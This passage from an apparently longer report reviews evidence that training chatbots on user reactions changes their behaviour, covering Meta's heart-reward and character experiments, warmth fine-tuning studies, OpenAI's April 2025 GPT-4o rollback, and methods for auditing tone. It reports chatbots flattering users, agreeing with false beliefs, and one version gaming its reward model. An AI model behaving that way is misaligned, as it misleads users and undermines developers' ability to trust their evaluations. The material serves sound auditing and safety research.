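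Some of the other changes are too small to interpret. The number of Qwen's posts flagged for encouraging unsafe acts rose from about 16 to 19, but when GPT-4o checked the untrained model's posts three times, its count varied between 14 and 20. In a human check of 20 posts, GPT-4o also missed four of the ten that a person had flagged for this reason.

The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, which occurred for both models, with both training methods and with both audiences. Populist language is also the closest of the five measures to outrage. One candidate's statement changed from describing a defender of the Constitution to opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on it, which adds a threat and someone to blame. This fits the evidence from social media that attacks on opponents attract engagement. But El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly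 chosen messages, so part of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's choices.

El and Zou also tested their simulated audience against real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' rate of 55.9%.

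The simulated customers therefore predicted real preferences fairly well in this case. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the true uncertainty is greater than reported. The check also covered only sales pitches and did not test whether people would still prefer a pitch if they knew it contained invented details.

### A comment writer trained on real likes

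Researchers can use real people's likes instead of a simulated audience if the training data come from a public platform. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, collected about 2.8 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on comments from the most-liked 10% and another on randomly chosen comments. The second copy is the kind of control that El and Zou lacked, because it also learned to write YouTube comments but from ones not selected for popularity.

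The team estimated how many likes each generated comment would get, without posting it, by using the number of likes on the most similar real comment. By this measure, the model trained on popular comments averaged 7.25 likes and the other model 2.20. When the team averaged over the two to five most similar comments instead, the first model's average was between about two and just over three times the second's.

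These estimates are rough. They are less reliable for the model trained on popular comments, because its comments were less similar to their nearest real matches. As with upvotes, the number of likes a real comment gets depends on more than its wording.

Dong and colleagues also trained models on comments that accepted climate change, denied it or denied it in extreme terms. The estimated number of likes was higher for extreme denial (2.37) than for ordinary denial (1.91), but highest for acceptance (3.23). The researchers set each model's position by selecting its training comments, so the experiment does not show that training on likes leads to denial. It would have been more informative to check whether the model trained on popular comments wrote angrier or less accurate comments than the model trained on random ones.

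### Warmth without an engagement reward

An engagement objective could also reduce accuracy indirectly, by making a model friendlier. Han and colleagues found that models trained to earn hearts had a more positive tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how a warmer tone affects a model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

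On factual and medical questions, the warm models were wrong more often than the originals by an average of 7.4 percentage points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The user's anger did not change the gap significantly.

A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

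The team ran several checks to test whether warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. The warm and cold styles may have differed in other ways, such as how directly they stated facts.

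GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, but it checked them against known answers, and the team compared its scores with human labels. The scores are therefore more trustworthy than judgements about vaguer qualities such as unsafe encouragement.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Williams and colleagues had warned that public benchmarks can miss the effects of training, and this study found the same problem in much larger models.

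This training did not use user reactions, so the study cannot show that engagement makes models less accurate. It shows that if engagement makes a model warmer, accuracy may suffer. Accuracy also fell, though less consistently, when the team instructed three of the original models to be warm without further training. The loss reached 14 points for one model when the question contained false beliefs.

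## Records from products whose training signals are known

Meta and OpenAI have both described how training on real users' reactions changed their chatbots, so auditors can compare a known signal with its effect on outputs. Rewards for approval made the chatbots more cheerful or more flattering, but other effects depended on which reaction the company had rewarded. One of Meta's models learned to end conversations early. That model provides the best evidence that the training signal caused the changes, because Meta trained an otherwise identical version without the engagement signal.

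### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues built a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that estimated the probability that a user would give a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

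The reward model could also predict how many heart reactions a whole chatbot would earn relative to another. The team had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's predicted scores. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model, alongside checks of factuality and safety, to block releases predicted to earn fewer hearts. Meta could therefore select for hearts at release even if it never trained a chatbot on them.

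For the training experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four replies to each prompt. Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the base policy. The scores for all three trained versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. Meta then ran a live A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts.

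| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase is a rise from only about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

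The most visible change was in tone. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so we can convert differences between them into preference rates. The gap of 0.25 between the versions with weights of 0 and 0.3 means that annotators would prefer the first version's reply about 56% of the time. The middle version's gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%. Han and colleagues describe these gaps as drops of 16% and 4%, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so those percentages mean little.

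Han and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that rewarding hearts changed the chatbot's manner and made its replies somewhat less helpful by annotators' standards. Whether it also made the chatbot less accurate is still unknown, because a lower helpfulness score doesn't show a loss of accuracy and the results for the three versions include no test of it. Han and colleagues expected their reward model to be useful only for tone and style, since it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

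### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often gave a heart when ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye every time. A heart-trained version also answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the version without the heart reward.

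An auditor who counted engagement hooks would have found fewer in the heart-trained versions, and might have concluded that Meta had not trained them for engagement. A reward for continuing the conversation should instead increase the number of hooks, since users are more likely to send another message after a question than after a goodbye. No single pattern reveals every engagement objective, so an auditor should work out what each plausible signal would favour and test for that.

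The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. In the version with the highest weight, about 2 more replies in every 100 contained "bye". If each of these extra replies was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, together they would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Farewells that didn't use the word may have added more, but most of the 28% increase probably came from the warmer tone. An odd phrase can therefore be a good clue to the training signal even if it has little to do with the signal's main effect.

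Rewarding hearts may not even have served Meta's longer-term goal. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return, but that correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return. The live test measured hearts but not retention, and Han and colleagues warn that early goodbyes could reduce engagement in the long run.

### Fifteen versions tuned for engagement

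Chai, a companion app, trained its chatbots for engagement in 2023, before Meta did. Meta's record of tuning its AI characters is unusually detailed, covering 15 versions in 2024 and 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024.

Nie and colleagues judged each later version by both breadth and depth because either can be misleading alone. Suppose ten people have access to the characters, and five of them chat on two days of the week. Four of them send 24 messages each and the fifth sends 4, so depth is 20 messages. If a new version drives the fifth person away, depth rises to 24 even though nobody is sending more messages. The loss shows up in breadth, which falls from 14% to 11%.

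The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were. The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only the predictions of continued chatting and thumbs-up, and only to help select examples for fine-tuning. The outputs therefore reflect hired annotators' ideas of what is engaging more directly than they reflect users' behaviour.

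The table compares each version released after the launch with the one before it. The win rates are the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher, first for prompts from users' conversations and then for prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
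| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues highlight gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, but these come from different versions. They write that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but by their figures only six had positive estimates for both, and only four had statistically significant gains in both. Even so, the results are convincing evidence that the process as a whole made the characters more engaging.

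It is weaker evidence that the wording of the replies caused the gains. Version 9 could generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version. Version 10 could also add images without being asked. Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its further gain, and an auditor who studied only the text would have missed it.

### A higher reward and less engagement

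Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' prompts, but the breadth of engagement barely changed and its depth fell. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The model had learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly but that people did not find more engaging.

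They responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and they write that later versions followed it. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts and the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates seems a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, though one failure is not enough to establish a pattern.

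Version 12 shows that an engagement objective can shape a model's outputs without making them more engaging, so auditors can't conclude from disappointing usage figures that the objective was absent.

The share of replies that an LLM judge labelled as positive in tone also rose, from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a published figure. About half of that rise came before the public launch, when Meta had little data on how ordinary users behaved. Annotators' preferences are a likely explanation for the early rise, but Meta also changed other parts of the training and published no version without the engagement rankings.

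The evidence on emojis is contradictory. Nie and colleagues report a 238.5% change in the share of replies containing emojis, with spikes in versions 11 and 12. But their detailed results show this share falling from 27.8% in version 1 to 16.7% in version 12, with a low of 10.3% in version 9. The two sets of figures may come from different test prompts. Emojis became more common in the team's separate reinforcement learning experiment, but the product's record does not show a lasting rise.

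Meta was also trying to remove these stylistic traces. It filtered its comparison data so that differences in length or emoji use would not dominate the rankings. When the characters overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", the team removed many of these phrases from the training data and prompts, and repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%. The average reply shrank from 68 tokens in version 8 to 45 in version 15. An auditor who looked for wordiness and emojis as signs of engagement training could easily have missed it in these characters.

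### Benchmark scores without a control

On some tests, the characters scored much lower than Llama 3.1 70B, the model they came from. Version 7 scored 50.5% on difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Llama, and 66.6% on basic programming, compared with 86.0%. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Version 7 scored 79.5% and Llama scored 83.6%.

Engagement training alone probably did not cause these drops, because the scores moved in different directions as the training continued. By version 14, after much more of it, the mathematics score had recovered to 58.7% and the MMLU score was 84.5%, slightly above Llama's, but the programming score had fallen further, to 55.8%.

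Every version also learned from data on safety, image generation and staying in character, any of which could have affected its scores. Training a model to write short, conversational replies might also make it worse at multi-step problems. Without a control like Han's version with a heart weight of zero, nobody can tell how much the engagement rankings contributed. Tests of mathematics and programming would not show whether a model had become more willing to agree with a user's mistake.

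### What a thumbs-up teaches

Nie and colleagues examined what their predictors of user reactions had learned, then decided against using them as direct rewards. They describe several biases, without giving figures, and an auditor could look for signs of each.

Users often ignored clarifying questions and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The thumbs-up predictor therefore scored long answers above questions that might have been more useful. An auditor could send a chatbot ambiguous requests, such as "fix the date in my report" with no report attached, and check whether it asks for the missing information less often than its base policy does.

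Users also tended to click thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments. The predictor learned to reward flattery for the same reason Han's reward model learned to reward goodbyes. The two findings come from different Meta products, which makes it more likely that the timing of clicks is a general problem.

The share of positive reactions also varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A predictor could therefore predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. Adding the same bonus to every reply to a prompt does little harm in reinforcement learning, but Meta's selection process kept the best reply to a prompt only if its score passed a threshold. If a predictor's score counted towards that threshold, kinds of conversation that attract more positive reactions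 could take up more of the next model's training set.

Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who was already delighted might give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer, and the predictor would attribute the thumbs-up to the answer. An auditor who uses conversation logs to learn which replies people like could make the same mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

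In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a direct reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the company used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A reward can lose its influence in this way even if nobody changes how it scores answers. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.4 higher than a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The two answers tie when the main reward's weight falls to 60%, and below that the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

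OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

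The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and one member told the reporters that it "felt off". The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the A/B results.

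OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models before release, and announce even subtle updates. These promises address the failure well, since OpenAI might have missed it again if it had only improved its metrics.

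In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But HH had also done well on daily return visits. If OpenAI used return visits to measure long-term satisfaction, it could choose the same kind of model again. To avoid that, it would need to ask people later whether the advice had helped them, or check the advice itself.

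### How much of the flattery came from the clicks

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its published account, where it calls this an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives results for a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal.

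The system message, a set of hidden instructions to the model, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour. For the first two days, an outside auditor could not have separated the message's effects from those of training. OpenAI still withdrew the model after changing the message, which suggests that the message was not the whole problem. The thumbs signal probably made the model more sycophantic, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

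The version that OpenAI restored is also a poor baseline. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was sycophantic too, and OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Excerpts from *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, help explain the sycophancy. People involved in training told the newspaper that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

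An auditor who compared the April update with the restored version would therefore have measured only the effect of the latest changes, not that of earlier training on users' choices. The excerpts also describe early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals but that improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users' growing preference for these versions was clearly not a sign of better reasoning, though it doesn't mean the versions were less accurate.

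### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company later scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to reduce it. This is similar to the penalty Shapira and colleagues derived in theory. On a fixed set of test prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

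The live results are more persuasive because they come from real conversations. But if OpenAI used similar scoring in training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects. GPT-5's share of factual claims containing errors was also 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but the two models differ in so many ways that the reduction in sycophancy may not have contributed to this improvement.

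GPT-5 launched with a router that chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each request. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models. Users' reactions could therefore affect an answer by changing which model wrote it, even if neither model had learned from those reactions. An auditor should record which model produced each answer wherever the product shows it.

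OpenAI also continued to set goals for engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman, the chief executive, called for "better use of user signals" in a later memo. Altman also wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between two answers. These goals gave staff a reason to optimise for approval, but a company can also gain users by making its product faster or more accurate.

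Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a revolt, partly over its successor's colder personality. Such a small group would barely change an average across all users. But if its members sent far more messages than other people, they could strongly influence a metric such as depth or any training signal that counts each message equally.

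In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement, states that the model "directly reflects user feedback". Users soon complained about responses that ended by teasing information instead of giving it. According to Particle.news, a news digest, OpenAI responded with a change meant to reduce phrases such as "you'll never believe". OpenAI advertised a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as having fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis.

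A reward for continued chatting would favour teasing endings, whereas Meta's heart reward would probably have discouraged them. A behavioural metric is therefore a more plausible cause than a reaction people give when they leave, but annotators' preferences or hidden instructions could also have produced the endings. The phrase "user feedback" could refer either to written complaints that staff read and acted on or to a reward built from clicks, so an auditor should ask OpenAI which it means.

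## Measuring emotional tone and intensity in outputs

An auditor can measure whether a chatbot's tone has changed between versions without seeing the developer's records. Tools for scoring emotion in text are cheap, but they make many mistakes on individual answers and often confuse topic with tone. Recent audits have found clear differences in tone between models, but almost no direct evidence that deployed chatbots' answers are expressing more outrage over time.

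### From a set of prompts to a verdict

A sentiment audit begins with a set of prompts like the ones real users send. The auditor sends each prompt several times to every version of the model under study, because answers vary from run to run. The auditor then scores all the answers with the same tool, compares the average scores, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. People should also read a sample of the answers without knowing which version wrote them, to check that the scores reflect something readers notice.

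Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, measured the tone of health advice from three OpenAI models. For each of 11 topics, such as diabetes and mental health, Scherr wrote a neutral question and a version that mentioned a social media influencer. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving 1,320 answers. Scherr scored the answers with VADER, which uses a list of positive and negative words, plus rules for features such as negation, to rate text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). GPT-4o's answers scored 0.20 above the overall average of 0.68, while those from GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid flagship at the time, scored 0.22 below it.

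GPT-5.2-thinking seems less cheerful than GPT-4o, but length may explain part of the difference, because its outputs averaged 423 words and GPT-4o's averaged 227. VADER adds up the scores of a text's words and converts the total *t* to *t*/√(*t*² + 15). A total of 4 becomes 0.72, while a text twice as long with the same mix of words has a total of 8, which becomes 0.90. If the topic calls for many negative words, extra length pushes the score toward −1 instead. No human readers checked the tone scores, and Scherr says the data cannot show what caused the differences between models.

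### Word lists, classifiers and LLM judges

VADER produces a single score, but other word lists rate valence and arousal separately. The largest, which Mohammad presents in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, began with about 20,000 English words and now has about 55,000 terms. On its original scale from 0 to 1, "love" scores 1.000 for valence and "toxic" 0.008, while "abduction" scores 0.990 for arousal and "siesta" 0.046. A program scores an answer by averaging the ratings of its words. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of such tools, lists another lexicon that rates about 10,000 words for the intensity of eight emotions, including anger and disgust.

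Word lists take no account of who is speaking or how. A calm summary of a furious speech will score as intense if it quotes the speech, and "Great, another delay" will probably score as positive. Versions of Mohammad's list in 108 other languages are automatic translations, so each translated word keeps the English word's rating even if it is much milder. Native speakers should check a sample before an auditor relies on the scores.

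*Ousiometrics* (2021) reports that valence and arousal are negatively correlated in this lexicon, so a chatbot that gets more questions about violence may seem to have become more intense. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) points out that very positive words also tend to have high arousal, so the relationship isn't linear. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing arousal only between answers with similar valence.

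Trained classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. Brady and colleagues built their outrage classifier from 26,000 tweets about five controversies. It agreed with a general negative-sentiment classifier on only 29% of the tweets, so negative sentiment is a poor substitute for outrage. Adding anger and disgust scores together may work better. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) used that method to estimate how fact-checks affect replies, and Brady's classifier gave a similar estimate.

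An LLM judge can follow a more precise instruction, such as to count anger only when the chatbot expresses it, not when it quotes someone else. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared GPT-5's labels with those of two student graders on about 1,100 ChatGPT replies. One label, escalation, applied to replies that raised the emotional tone or the stakes of the story. GPT-5's escalation scores correlated at about 0.5 with each grader's, slightly better than the graders' scores correlated with each other (0.45). The two graders' sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.21. When people agree so little, the definition needs refining before any judge can apply it reliably.

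The table compares several tools with human labels. It includes classifiers that *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* (2023) tested on tweets. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases the tool finds, and a perfect tool scores 1.

| Tool | Texts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage classifier | Tweets about five controversies | F1 0.71, accuracy 75% |
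| Toxicity classifier | Tweets about abortion | F1 0.90 |
| Insult classifier | Tweets about abortion | F1 0.72 |
| Hate-speech classifier | Tweets about abortion | F1 0.66 |
| GPT-5 judging escalation | ChatGPT replies | Correlation 0.52 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5 judging sycophancy | ChatGPT replies | Correlation 0.38 to 0.42 |

Classifiers with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. The insult classifier was correct on 90% of the tweets it flagged but missed 39% of the insults. The hate-speech classifier found 81% of the hate speech, but 44% of its flags were wrong.

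False alarms matter more when classifying chatbot answers than tweets about a scandal. Between 20% and 53% of the tweets in Brady's five sets expressed outrage, and the share in ordinary chatbot answers is probably far lower. Suppose a classifier catches 75% of outraged answers and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If 1% of answers are outraged, it will flag 25.5% of all answers, and 97% of those flags will be false. If outrage then doubles to 2%, the flagged share will rise only to 26%. An auditor therefore needs people to label a sample of the chatbot's own answers, both flagged and unflagged, to estimate these error rates.

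LLM judges need the same check. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes texts that passed human review but that GPT-4o mini marked as faulty, so it treats the judge's verdicts as secondary evidence.

### Why a single score misses flattery and intensity

A scale from positive to negative scores cheerful flattery as positive. If a chatbot starts calling every business plan brilliant, its average score will rise, just as it would if the chatbot became more polite. A sentiment score alone could not have shown whether Han's more cheerful chatbots, which were trained on heart reactions, also flattered people more.

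The average sentiment score can also stay the same while every answer becomes more emotional. Suppose all of an old version's answers score 0. In the new version, half are ecstatic and score +0.6, and half are furious and score −0.6, so the average is still 0. Measuring arousal or the spread of the sentiment scores would reveal the change.

A fall in the score is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.2-thinking's lower score in Scherr's audit could mean less praise, more warnings or more anger. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) compared eight models' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. GPT-4o mini had the highest negative sentiment but the lowest fear, so a model's rank can reverse from one measure to another. Fear scores were high for every model, averaging 0.616, probably because answers about anxiety have to mention fear.

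### Comparing versions fairly

The most useful comparison is between successive versions of a model given identical prompts, because differences in topic then can't explain differences in tone. The base policy's answers are another baseline, if the auditor can get them. Answers written by people show how much emotion the topic calls for, but a gap between a model and people is not evidence of drift. In *Outraged AI* (2025), for example, four models reported more negative emotion and higher arousal than human participants did after an unfair division of money. That could reflect the models' pretraining, how the researchers asked the question, or later tuning.

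Evaluators should phrase each question both neutrally and emotionally. One prompt might ask how to recover a deposit from a landlord, and the other might ask the same thing while calling the landlord a thief. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) used this approach with GPT-4. The pairs help distinguish a model that copies a user's anger from one that introduces it. Suppose the old version of a model gives outraged answers to 2% of neutral prompts and 10% of angry ones. If the new version's figures are 2% and 25%, it has become more likely to join in with angry users. If they are 12% and 20%, it now adds outrage more often even when the user expressed none.

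Emotional phrasing can also change the substance of an answer. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions such as pride or fear to descriptions of the same moral situation and found that this reversed up to 20% of models' yes-or-no judgements. People showed no systematic shift. The auditor should therefore score each answer for both tone and accuracy, under both phrasings. If the answers become angrier but contain no more errors, the audit has found a change of style, and any claim about accuracy needs other evidence.

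Auditors should also control for length and persona. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results keeps long answers from drifting to the ends of VADER's scale. Where possible, auditors should keep hidden instructions, saved memories and personality settings the same across model versions, because any of them can change tone without retraining. If one prompt produces unusually negative answers, removing its sentences one at a time can identify the cause. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses this kind of method and averages the sentiment of ten outputs for each prompt.

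### LMArena's attempt to separate tone from substance

Votes between two answers reflect both what the answers say and how they say it. LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, tried to separate the two in April 2025. As LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The company then fitted a logistic regression, which in outline works as follows:

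log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (coefficient × difference in feature).

The features were tone, number of emojis, length and formatting. Suppose a cheerful model wins 55% of its votes against a plain one, which is a log-odds of 0.20. If tone accounts for 0.15 of that, the remaining gap in strength is 0.05, and the cheerful model would win only about 51% of votes if both had the same tone.

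In LMArena's analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, neutral tone −0.026 and negative tone −0.043, while the number of emojis had almost no effect. These sizes depend on how LMArena scaled each feature, so they are only roughly comparable. When LMArena left out length and formatting, the coefficient for very positive tone rose to 0.042, so about a third of the apparent benefit of that tone came from very positive answers also being longer or formatted differently. With all the controls in place, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

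Before any controls, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. With the controls, the coefficient for very negative tone was close to zero (−0.003). This gives little reason to think that voters reward anger, but the category also includes sarcasm and blunt criticism, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of outrage.

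LMArena's own examples show that its tone labels can coincide with corrections and mistakes. One user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot correctly replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense, and LMArena uses the reply as an example of very negative tone. Its example of negative tone answers "seven" to a riddle about how many sisters a girl has, when the right answer is one. Voters who rejected answers like these may have disliked the tone, the correction or the mistake.

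LMArena acknowledges that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated for reasons the regression doesn't account for. The adjusted ranking also still measures preference, so an auditor can't treat it as a ranking of accuracy. For example, an answer that agrees with a user's mistake in a neutral tone would keep all its votes.

### How many outputs an audit needs

Small changes in tone are hard to detect. Suppose the share of flagged answers is *p* in the old version and *q* in the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with a test at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly

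*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

independent answers from each version. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A rise from 10% to 12% needs about 3,800 answers per version.

Averages are even less sensitive when a model treats a small group differently, as it did in Williams's experiments. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 60% for 2% of users and stays at 10% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 11%. Detecting that one-point rise takes about 14,700 answers per version. If the auditor knows which users are affected and samples them directly, about a dozen answers per version are enough. The formula is rough for such small samples, though, so 20 would be safer. An auditor with conversation logs would need to search those of about 600 randomly chosen users to find a dozen from the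 group.

Errors in the scoring tool increase these numbers. With the classifier that catches 75% of real cases and wrongly flags 25% of the others, a true rise from 10% to 12% appears as a rise from 30% to 31%. Detecting this rise takes about 33,000 answers per version, almost nine times as many as with a perfect tool.

Asking the same question many times does not make up for having few questions, because the answers resemble each other. Scherr calculated that, because of clustering by topic, the 1,320 health answers were equivalent to about 29 independent ones for sentiment. That figure is too low for comparing models, since every model answered the same questions and differences between topics largely cancel out. The main weakness is that there were only 22 distinct questions. More repetitions would make the result more precise for those 22, but would not show whether it holds for others.

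Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy, equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 17%. They treated this number as a minimum and not a guarantee. It applies to comparing one rate with a fixed value. Comparing two separate samples would take about 393 questions in each, though asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number.

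### Interfaces and unannounced updates

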